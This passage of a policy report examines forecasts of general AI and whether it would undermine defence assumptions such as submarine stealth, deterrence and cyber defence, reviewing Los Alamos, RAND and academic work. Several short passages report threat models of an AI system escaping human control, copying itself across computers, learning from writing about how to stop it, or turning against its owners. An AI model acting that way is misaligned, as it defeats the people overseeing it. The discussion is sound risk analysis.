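|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
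| AI Digest's participants, for 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | The first general AI system, including the robot task | 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| The Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if by 2100 |
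| The Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Different definitions explain only some of this spread. AI Digest's participants and the researchers in the 2023 survey both forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet their dates were 17 years apart. AI Digest's participants even gave an earlier date for this than Metaculus gave for AI that can assemble a model car and pass a few tests. The dates also depend a good deal on who answers, and people who think general AI is close are more likely to read a newsletter about it.

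The dates are also unstable. In AI Impacts' previous survey, researchers had given 2060 for "every task" and 2164 for "all occupations". Within a year, the first date moved 13 years closer and the second 48 years closer. A forecast that can move that far in a year is a poor basis for deciding when a submarine or an air defence system must be ready.

Even within one survey, an average leaves out most of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Almost all the forecasts described much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were warning about. Those executives know about unreleased models, but they also gain if investors believe progress will be fast.

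### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may eventually forecast technology better than people do. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus and concluded that they might match an average user of a forecasting site but fell short of superforecasters, the best human forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its paid professionals by the middle of 2027.

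The gap then closed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its benchmark of real events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to divide a question into parts, search for recent information and combine the results. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it.

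Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Institute's claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. The Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and relies on a statistical method to compare them with newer AI. Those superforecasters mostly worked alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. When the Institute showed GPT-4.5 market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable each year, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

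Planners also need answers to conditional questions, such as Poast's question about how sanctions would change the chance of an Iranian bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested it about a year earlier. Specialists at the Institute expected AI to improve gradually.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of technology forecasting, reported in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. In May 2026 they built a set of questions called CUSP, starting with 4,760 scientific advances from between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked each of six models about the advances that came after its training data ended. In the yes-or-no questions, they described either the real finding or an altered version and asked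 whether a method would show it by a certain date.

The models were right 45 to 53% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, but Wu and colleagues corrected the models' scores for any tendency to favour one answer, and the same correction would presumably bring "always no" down to 50%. In one example, GPT-5.4 rejected a real finding about opioid drugs as too specific to be likely, then accepted an altered version that was false.

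The models did much better when they had to pick, from four options, the approach that had led to an advance. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time. When it had to propose an approach itself, its answers were often feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the method scientists had used. Knowing which ideas are plausible evidently did not help much in predicting which would work. Letting the models search for material published before the cutoff improved their forecasts but did not remove the problem.

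All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by between 5 months and 3 years. The design of the test produces some of this error, so the result doesn't by itself show that AI shares the human habit of underestimating progress. The date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026 and leave out those that people expected by then but that didn't arrive. Even a forecaster with no bias would tend to predict dates that are too late for the advances included.

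The results from CUSP and the tournaments are compatible. Many tournament questions are about prices, elections and other things with a long history of similar cases, while each CUSP question is about a single new finding. CUSP also tested fairly general models, the newest being GPT-5.4, without the specialised software that the best tournament systems use. Nobody has published a comparable test of those systems on scientific advances.

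AI offers one way to learn faster from long forecasts. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date, compare its forecasts with what happened next, and repeat this as often as they like. This doesn't work with a person who already knows what happened. But testing a twenty-year forecast would require a model that had learned nothing from the last twenty years, and most of the text that makes current models capable was written during those years.

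The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, a British company that builds AI forecasters, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that look years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check this.

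## The case that general AI would make defence assumptions obsolete

Some defence researchers argue that general AI could make a plan obsolete even if every weapon in it still worked. The plan to rely on Columbia-class submarines until 2084, for example, assumes that an opponent will need rare experts, many years and a great deal of money to find one. If general AI could do the experts' work quickly and cheaply, that assumption would fail, and the opponent might learn to track the submarines decades earlier than their designers had reason to expect.

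Generous and colleagues make this case in their Los Alamos paper, though as of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They write about "powerful AI" rather than general AI, so parts of their argument could apply to systems that fall short of skilled people in many fields.

They chose to warn about a whole class of threats, which is often easier than working out how an opponent would build each one. They also worry that fixing a few known weaknesses would leave planners unprepared for a much wider change.

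### Two clocks

According to Generous and colleagues, defence planning depends on how fast a country develops its own defences and how fast science and technology advance. The pace of science and technology determines what opponents can build. As long as both rates stay familiar, designers can estimate what a weapon will face during its working life. Generous and colleagues expect AI to speed up science while weapons programmes stay slow, so the estimate could be out of date before the weapon enters service.

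Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes ten years. If AI doubled the pace of science, opponents would make as much progress in that time as they would otherwise make in 20 years. At ten times the pace, they would make a century's worth.

AI could also speed up weapons programmes, but Generous and colleagues point out that the American government lacks the computing and flexible procurement it would need to use the best models widely in defence. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, describes a more basic obstacle in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks general AI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks, but that laboratories, factories, test ranges and the supply of battlefield data would then become the bottleneck.

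Those bottlenecks would slow an attacker as well. An opponent that needs a new fleet of undersea sensors has to build and test them, which could take as long as the defender's own programmes. But if it needs only better software for sensors it already owns, it could use a new idea within days. The argument about the two clocks is therefore strongest for threats that consist mainly of software or reuse existing equipment.

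AI may speed up science partly because it can combine ideas from distant fields. Generous and colleagues cite a study of important innovations in materials, which found that discovery slowed by more than 50% on average, and by more than a decade in some cases, when the researchers who knew the necessary concepts were several personal connections apart. A model trained on the literature of every field can combine these concepts without the researchers having to meet. But it still has to identify which combinations are worth trying, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 were much better at recognising a successful scientific approach than at proposing one.

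### What an analyst would have predicted

To show how far AI can upset a forecast, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who extrapolates existing trends in protein structure, weather simulation and materials discovery. Weather simulations resemble those that weapon designers use, and new materials could improve armour, stealth and hypersonic missiles.

| Field | Earlier rate of progress | Time needed at that rate | Year of the AI result |
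|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 0.82 percentage points a year, reaching 32% in 2016 | 59 more years to reach 80% | 2020 |
| Weather simulation | Speed doubles every 18 months | 23 years to become 45,000 times faster | 2022 |
| New stable crystals | 2,500 a year | 152 years to find 381,000 | 2023 |

The arithmetic holds up in all three cases, but the comparisons are not equally good.

Protein structure prediction is the best of these examples. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, the second version of AlphaFold usually scored above 80 out of 100 even on the hardest proteins in the 2020 competition, while the next-best predictions for those proteins scored below 60. Earlier scores may have understated progress, though. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, a report on the previous competition, warns that the proteins differ each time and had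 become larger. The AI result has lasted, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small improvement by 2022 and almost none in 2024, probably because predictions for single proteins already match experiments about as closely as they can.

The weather example is weaker. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) reports the speed-up. Waiting 23 years for faster hardware gives a date of 2045 only if the count starts in 2022, when the model appeared. An analyst in 2010 who wanted simulations 45,000 times faster than those of the day would have predicted 2033.

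FourCastNet also predicted only 20 variables at five heights in the atmosphere, while the conventional model predicted more than 150 at over 50 heights. FourCastNet's forecasts were about as accurate as the conventional model's for up to three days ahead and slightly less accurate for the rest of the week. Later that year, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, reported a larger speed-up, of 80,000 times, but still described the accuracy as only "approaching" that of the best conventional forecasts.

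The AI model learned from a detailed reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, which scientists had made by combining observations with a conventional simulation. The designer of a new kind of weapon has no comparable record. A network could learn from existing weapon simulations instead, but it might then reproduce their errors. The weather example shows that AI can do a well-understood calculation with far less computing, which is useful to a weapon designer but different from discovering new physics.

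The materials result is the most disputed. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks at Google to predict which arrangements of atoms would be stable, then checked the candidates with physics calculations. They reported 381,000 new stable crystals. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but the rest were predictions.

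The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the database and matched every one to a known crystal structure. The main problem was that the calculations assumed a temperature of absolute zero, at which similar metal atoms occupy separate, orderly positions. At the temperatures chemists use to make most such compounds, those atoms would mix at random, so many apparently new crystals would turn out to be variants of familiar ones. The database also includes 41,667 entries, about 11% of the total, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

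DeepMind stands by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. Ten entries are also a small sample. If a quarter of the predicted crystals were really new, finding them at the old rate would still have taken 38 years. But a planner needs to know when an opponent will have better armour, which depends on whether someone can make the material and whether it is useful.

Making the materials has been slower than predicting them. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, describes a project in which AI screened a long list of possible compounds and researchers chose six to make, producing one new crystal. Robots may speed up this step. In 2023, an automated laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Critics objected that chemists had made some of them before and that the robots had misidentified others, and a correction in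 January 2026 reduced the number to 36. By comparison, one materials scientist told Dairaghi that a chemist might produce only one or two materials in five years.

### Many cheap attempts instead of a few experts

Countries have organised military research around the scarcity of talent. They assume that a hard problem needs the best people in the field, that a complex advance needs many kinds of experts working together, and that trying ten thousand solutions would cost too much. Generous and colleagues argue that AI has already made some assumptions like these false.

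The paper's main example is code-breaking. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, so a fast way to do this would expose an opponent's secrets. In the example, six mathematicians each earn $20,000 a month and produce one promising idea a year. The team costs $1.44 million a year, which the paper rounds to a million. The paper estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

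At $300 per thousand attempts, the team's annual salaries would pay for 4.8 million AI attempts. The AI would be better value even if each attempt had only a millionth of the team's chance of success. Generous and colleagues compare this to strip-mining. Most attempts can be worthless as long as one works and someone can recognise it cheaply.

The cost of checking each idea is therefore critical. The table adds that cost to both the team's idea and each AI attempt:

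| Cost of checking one idea | AI attempts for the price of one idea from the team |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 million |
| $1,000 | 1,440 |
| $100,000 | 15 |
| $1 million | 2.4 |

A computer can check a factoring method by running it on a large number and multiplying the factors it finds. The paper's other examples include shaped charges (explosives that concentrate their force in one direction) and new ways to identify undersea vehicles. A better method of analysing old sonar recordings would also be cheap to check, but a new undersea sensor needs trials at sea, where AI would lose most of its cost advantage.

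The calculation also does not estimate how likely any attempt is to succeed. If no fast factoring method exists, no number of attempts will find one. Repeated attempts by one model also tend to share blind spots, which is presumably part of why they helped less than independent attempts would have in Krajewski and colleagues' coding tests. Generous and colleagues admit that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents would discover on a supercomputer, and think the only way to find out is to try. They guess that adversaries already generate tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs a week this way, or soon will, but offer no evidence for that number.

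### The assumptions at risk

Several of the assumptions that worry Generous and colleagues concern deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the response would be too damaging. This works only if the victim can strike back and knows whom to strike. If an attacker thinks each condition has a 95% chance of being met, it expects retaliation about 90% of the time. If AI lowered both chances to 50%, the attacker would expect retaliation only 25% of the time.

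The ability to strike back depends on submarines, missiles and command systems surviving an attack. AI might help an opponent find a way to disable them, and the defender might need ten years or more to fix the weakness. Generous and colleagues also doubt that a fix would always exist. They would rather prepare many different ways of retaliating, including designs the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

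A country can identify a nuclear attacker fairly reliably because satellites detect missile launches and scientists can analyse the debris. AI could make other kinds of attack more attractive by helping to design cyberattacks that are hard to trace or biological weapons that take effect long after their release. It could also produce false evidence that points to someone else.

Planners assume that only a state or a large, well-funded organisation can build a weapon capable of killing huge numbers of people, because such weapons have required many experts. AI could supply some of that expertise to a small group. Generous and colleagues say individuals and small groups do not yet seem able to threaten a nation's survival with AI, but suspect that only the current state of the technology prevents it. They have no satisfactory solution. Users can often get around a model's safeguards, freely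 available models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and governments are reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

Deterrence also assumes a human opponent who fears punishment. An AI system outside human control might have no territory, population or income to threaten, and it might copy itself to many computers. Generous and colleagues want the government to study such systems on a machine with no outside connection and to prepare teams to respond if one escapes. They also worry that AI models learn from public writing about how to detect and stop such models, and they compare this to giving an opponent one's war plans.

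AI could also change how a crisis grows into a war. Planners usually picture escalation as a ladder of steps that each side can recognise. A lead of a few months in AI might give one side such an advantage that its rival would consider attacking data centres, and nobody knows how the side that owned them would respond. Generous and colleagues ask whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets, and recommend that governments agree on rules before a crisis.

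A less obvious assumption is that a country can judge what its rivals might invent by looking at its own research. This was reasonable while all countries depended on human scientists with similar training. If AI systems find methods that people would not have considered, a country without such systems will have little idea what to expect from its rivals.

This is the main reason Generous and colleagues propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing centre where government laboratories would use AI agents to look for new threats and new defences. They also want closer work with AI companies and a separate organisation inside the laboratories to test new ways of working. Los Alamos's own AI office helped fund the paper, and the laboratory could expect to benefit from the investment. The argument may still be right, but Lin's history of weapons programmes is a reason to look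 for support from people with less to gain.

### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presents a similar case in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He drew it from a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. They define general AI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and expect it to create five problems:

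- A country might suddenly gain a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its opponent unable to retaliate in kind.
- General AI might change the balance of power more broadly, for example by favouring forces that search over forces that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
- It might explain to people without expert training how to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act independently, against the wishes of the people who built it.
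- The race to build it might make war more likely.

The broad shift in power that Mitre describes could happen without a sudden breakthrough. He cites research on military history suggesting that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. A country could therefore lose its advantage simply because a rival reorganised its forces around general AI more quickly. Such a shift would give planners more warning than a wonder weapon would, but it would threaten more of their assumptions.

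If one government believes that a rival in the race to build general AI is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may attack first, even if the belief is false. The assumption that a rival will stay cautious could therefore fail years before general AI arrives, or even if it never does.

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports Mitre's warning that easing one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, a government that rushed to develop a wonder weapon before its rival would intensify the race.

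Mitre illustrates how much could change by asking what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. He presents this as a plausible event to plan for, not as a forecast. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept that the timing and effects of general AI are uncertain, but argue that assuming it will not arrive would leave the government without ideas if it did.

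### Three versions of the claim

People who say that general AI would make defence assumptions obsolete may mean that it would change some of them, that it would change most of them, or that any forecast made before it arrived would be worthless. The conditions that would make each claim true are very different.

Some defence assumptions would fail if AI removed a shortage of talent, time or money in just one important area, even if it could not match people at most other intellectual work. Cyberattack is the most likely area, because attackers can test code privately, copy it for almost nothing and use it without building a factory. Planners would then have to find and replace the assumptions that depended on the shortage, but they could keep the rest of the plan.

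For most assumptions to fail, AI would have to replace experts in many fields, including those where progress depends on physical experiments. Opponents would need access to it and would have to turn its ideas into working weapons before defenders could respond. The defenders' own use of AI would also have to be insufficient to restore the balance. Lavelle's article supports the first condition better than the others, since the bottlenecks he describes would delay everyone's weapons. Generous and colleagues' position is between "some" and "most" assumptions failing. They want the country to strengthen its existing forces, but think those forces can't preserve security without entirely new defences.

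In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) comes closest to saying that general AI would make all earlier forecasts worthless. He predicts "an immediate and total disruption to strategic thought" within about a decade. He also defines general AI more strictly than RAND does, as a system far more intelligent than people in every relevant field.

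In Zweibelson's account, an AI system first learns to produce a good doctoral thesis in a month. Its owners run a thousand copies, and the copies use what they discover to improve the system. A society with this technology might then make a century's progress in ten years. He compares this to Germany entering the Second World War with stealth bombers. He also points out that nuclear weapons do only what people built them to do, whereas an advanced AI system could turn against its owners.

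A general AI might win a war without destroying an army, and soldiers might never leave their barracks. Zweibelson describes a "phantasmal war", in which AI floods a society with false information and disrupts its institutions until people no longer agree on what is real. He thinks existing theories of war could still help countries competing to build general AI, but would be useless against a system that nobody controlled.

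Every earlier forecast would become worthless only if AI improved very quickly after reaching human level, and the need for factories, energy and experiments did little to slow its effects. Zweibelson thinks it might take less than a year to get from general AI to a system that could run a whole society. Even forecasts based on physics would have to stop being useful. O'Hanlon expected submarines to stay hidden partly because water absorbs light. A more intelligent AI would not change that, although it might find another way to detect them.

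Zweibelson's own advice relies on ordinary forecasts. He wants the United States and its allies to restrict exports of advanced chips and to reach general AI one or two years before China. That strategy assumes that China will need those chips, that the restrictions will work and that the lead will be long enough. If general AI made every earlier forecast worthless, these forecasts would be worthless too.

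Whether general AI would make a forecast obsolete also depends on when it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming it arrives by 2100, while forecasters on Metaculus expected it in 2032. A 2026 forecast about the weapons of 2046 would be safe if general AI arrived in 2050, but not if it arrived in 2032. Both dates fall within the Columbia class's working life.

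## The case that most defence assumptions would survive

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, University of Pennsylvania political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that the first country to build general AI would gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than people tend to expect. He examines only what general AI could do in a war, not when it will arrive. He considers two possible benefits for commanders, better decisions and faster ones.

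### Better decisions

Commanders who act predictably tend to lose, so they learn to vary what they do. Suppose a defender can hold only one of two roads and chooses it by tossing a coin. An attacker with perfect judgement will still run into the defenders half the time, because a coin toss has no pattern to discover. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect strategist would lose a significant share of the time.

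Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany misled the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have sent forces to the Ardennes and cut off the German army. A general AI might have picked the same plan as the best available gamble, but it could not have removed the risk. Weisiger also points out that current AI solves hard problems yet makes basic mistakes. Opponents would look for similar weaknesses in a military AI.

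Deciding by coin toss stops an attacker from predicting the decision, but it doesn't hide a tank or a submarine. If AI made sensors good enough to show which road the defenders were on, the attacker would no longer have to guess. This part of the argument therefore supports the claim that plans would stay secret better than the claim that weapons would stay hidden.

Attackers would also still suffer heavy losses when breaking through prepared defences. Attacking troops who gather in one place draw heavy fire, while defenders can spread out, take cover and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the whole battle might find the route through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects losses to be high even on that route.

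### Faster decisions

A general AI might direct swarms of drones faster than any human defender could react. Weisiger expects opponents to adapt, as both sides have in Ukraine, where drones led to new jamming systems and simple nets. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, and few systems survive for long under modern firepower. An army that relied on general AI would have to keep replacing its drones and other equipment, so factory output would limit what it could do.

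He does expect the gap between modern and outdated armies to widen. But an advanced army without general AI would be at less of a disadvantage than an outdated one, partly because simpler AI already provides much of the benefit of speed.

Victory on the battlefield would not guarantee political control either. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that any AI could write messages so persuasive that people would act against their core interests. People might resist harder if they suspected that a message came from an enemy's AI. This argument works well against the idea of winning a war by persuasion, but less well against Zweibelson's "phantasmal war", which aims to confuse people. Weisiger accepts that AI propaganda can make people distrust even genuine messages.

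Weisiger considers nuclear weapons easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. As long as that is true, he can hardly imagine a rational leader trying to disarm a nuclear power.

Weisiger's essay is short, uses past wars as evidence and gives no probabilities. It is mainly about whether general AI would win wars, which is not quite the same as whether each defence assumption would hold. If an opponent learned to track Columbia-class submarines, for example, the United States might still deter an attack with its other weapons.

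### Where the RAND contributors disagree

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines the same dispute. RAND commissioned the collection with Perry World House, a research centre at Weisiger's university. Among the contributors, the political scientist James Fearon comes closest to Weisiger's view, and his claim covers AI from today's systems to ones far more intelligent than people.

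Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won conflicts between major powers. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that became enormously rich through AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

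General AI would change this only if it made possible an almost perfect disarming attack or an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks no AI could break the laws of physics, predict a private coin toss, or foresee events that depend on more information than anyone can collect. Even a brilliant weapon design would need factories, and thousands of people would have to change how they work. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but sees little use in planning against unlimited powers. Much of his disagreement with Zweibelson is therefore about which powers to assume AI would have.

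Two other contributors disagree about how fast AI should advance. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before general AI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have. She would prefer fast, fairly open progress, and hopes that general AI could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that people can't stop the escalation.

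Their timelines also differ widely. Kreps puts full general AI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Brundage also thought AI would probably be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025. That seems to have been too early, since OpenAI's agents were still failing at most research tasks lasting a few hours in March 2026. Kreps's proposal depends on governments revealing enough for rivals to judge their progress, and she acknowledges that a country hoping for a temporary lead might refuse.

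Karl Mueller of RAND shares Mitre's worry that a government might attack first because of a false belief about a rival's AI. Brundage thinks the pressure to do so could become overwhelming. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, because no leader could test the plan, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that governments would also find it hard to reassure each other, because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to economic and military secrets.

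### Cyber defence

Many defence plans assume that breaking into a large, well-run network takes rare skills and a lot of time. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in 2026 with a simulated 32-step network attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If both versions had the same 45% chance of success, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. It matters more that a model could complete such a long sequence at all. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model would need a more than 98% chance of success at each step to have a 60% chance of completing all 32.

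The simulation left out defenders who watch for intruders and act when they see one. If such defenders had a 2% chance of stopping the attack at each step, the 60% success rate would fall to about 31%. With a 5% chance, it would fall to about 12%. But an attacker with a 12% chance against each of ten similar organisations would have about a 70% chance of breaking into at least one, if the attempts were independent. Outside simulations, AI agents reached real organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026.

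Weisiger agrees that general AI would probably outperform people most clearly in cyberattack. But he argues that it would have no reliable way to reach systems with no outside connection, and that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, although Russia has had every reason to try in Ukraine. The first point is too strong, because disconnecting a system makes an attack harder and slower but not impossible. The Stuxnet software damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, after people carried it in on portable drives.

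Fearon thinks AI could also help defenders find and close weaknesses, so he is unsure which side would gain if both had it. He adds that attackers who could not trust their own computers might be less willing to start a war. An attack on nuclear communications would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered.

The assumption that few people can attack a network looks weak, because a model can be copied and run many times. A much stronger assumption is that no cyberattack could disarm a nuclear power, because an attacker would have to break into many separate systems at the right moment and then follow up with weapons.

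### Finding submarines

Two recent studies conclude that missile submarines will stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds that only AI would improve detection, and only gradually, when applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

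Stefanick's argument starts with noise. Sonar software has to decide, thousands or even millions of times an hour, whether a faint sound is a submarine or just the sea. If it made a million decisions an hour and was wrong once in a million, it would raise 24 false alarms a day. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss quiet submarines. Better software can improve this trade-off, and so can listening for longer or with more microphones. But the sea distorts sound as it travels, which limits how much any of these methods can help.

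Submarines have become quieter, and Stefanick thinks passive detection ranges are shrinking despite better sonar. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Submarines are also hard to detect by other means. A submarine's magnetic field is detectable only at short range, and Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find a deep, slow submarine from its effects on the surface.

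He also calculates how long a search would take. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea near Russia or China. Each searcher travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres. There are no false alarms, nobody interferes, and the searchers know roughly where each target patrols. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Moving targets can slip into water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding any one of them within t days is roughly

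1 − e^(−t/63)

Stefanick estimates a 77% chance of finding all five after 180 days, but only about 10% after 60. The table uses the same formula to estimate the effect of longer detection ranges. It also includes an area of 30 million square kilometres, because American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres.

| Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days, 3 million km² | Chance in 30 million km² |
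|---|---|---|
| 10 km | about 10% | less than 0.001% |
| 20 km | 45% | 0.02% |
| 160 km | almost 100% | 30% |

Doubling the range would make a large difference near the Russian or Chinese coast but hardly any in the open ocean, so the United States is in a safer position than its rivals. Even in the last row, the five submarines are found at different times over two months, and a successful attack would require knowing where all five are at once.

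The other side's best argument rests on the 160-kilometre detection range. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that ships and uncrewed vessels can now tow active sonars, which send out sound and listen for echoes, and detect submarines at 100 miles (160 kilometres) or more. Stefanick objects that a submarine can usually hear active sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so its captain can steer clear. The formula does not account for this, so 30% is probably too high. But a navy with enough cheap uncrewed vessels might not care that the enemy could hear them.

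Following submarines with underwater drones looks harder. When a drone's battery ran out, another would have to take over wherever the submarine was. Stefanick calculates that if drones could signal each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. Even that range is optimistic, because a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres could reveal the drones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* nonetheless predicts that uncrewed vessels will eventually be able to track American missile submarines, since submarines would struggle to detect slow, small drones.

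Other warnings are harder to assess. City St George's' *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide* suggests that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s as AI connects many kinds of sensor. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that such a system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. It also cites two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, who say this would require several layers of connected sensors. Horowitz (2026) told a US commission on China that China wants to challenge American undersea power but does not yet have the capacity. He calls his conclusions tentative because little information is public.

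The Columbia class is due to serve until 2084, but Stefanick's forecast that submarines will stay hidden covers only about the next 20 years, little more than a third of the time until then.

### Finding mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks are easier to find than submarines because light and radar travel much farther through air and space than through water. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, with ordinary cameras makes camouflage much less effective. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) had already described American efforts to find missiles in North Korea and Iran this way.

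Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, agree that new technologies could make submarines, trucks and bombers easier to track, but note that these technologies could also improve deception, communications and warning of an attack. Conventional weapons face the same contest between tracking and evasion. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, questions whether American mobile launchers could survive against China and suggests that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial.

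The most detailed case for a successful nuclear first strike is pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which argues that a country with a large enough lead in AI could prepare one in two to five years, perhaps in the mid-2030s. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known bases in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning would not need to search for them. Only a few submarines at sea would be missing from the target list.

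This is a weakness, and better hiding places don't help launchers that stay in their bases. But the defender can send them out on patrol without any new technology. pimpale accepts that defenders could also build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, though he thinks the attacker's AI would find ways around them faster. More patrols might also be dangerous, because keeping nuclear weapons on higher alert leaves less time to recognise a false alarm.

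The attack would also have to be almost perfect. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, at least one would survive 87% of the time. pimpale therefore relies on missile defence to stop missiles from the surviving launchers. The United States has 44 interceptors, which he rates as 55% accurate. Firing four at every missile would give a 96% chance of stopping it, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles. His plan needs about 100,000 more interceptors in space, at a fraction of today's cost.

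Fearon doubts that anyone could trust such a system, because a realistic test of the whole attack is impossible. A threatened country could also turn to weapons that missile defences don't cover. Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo, for example, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. pimpale's argument is more useful as a list of things to watch for than as a reason to think deterrence will fail by a particular date.

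### Weapons built by non-experts

Fearon and Brundage disagree about much else, but both worry that AI will help small groups build biological weapons. Fearon thinks this problem deserves much more attention than "wonder weapons", another of RAND's five problems.

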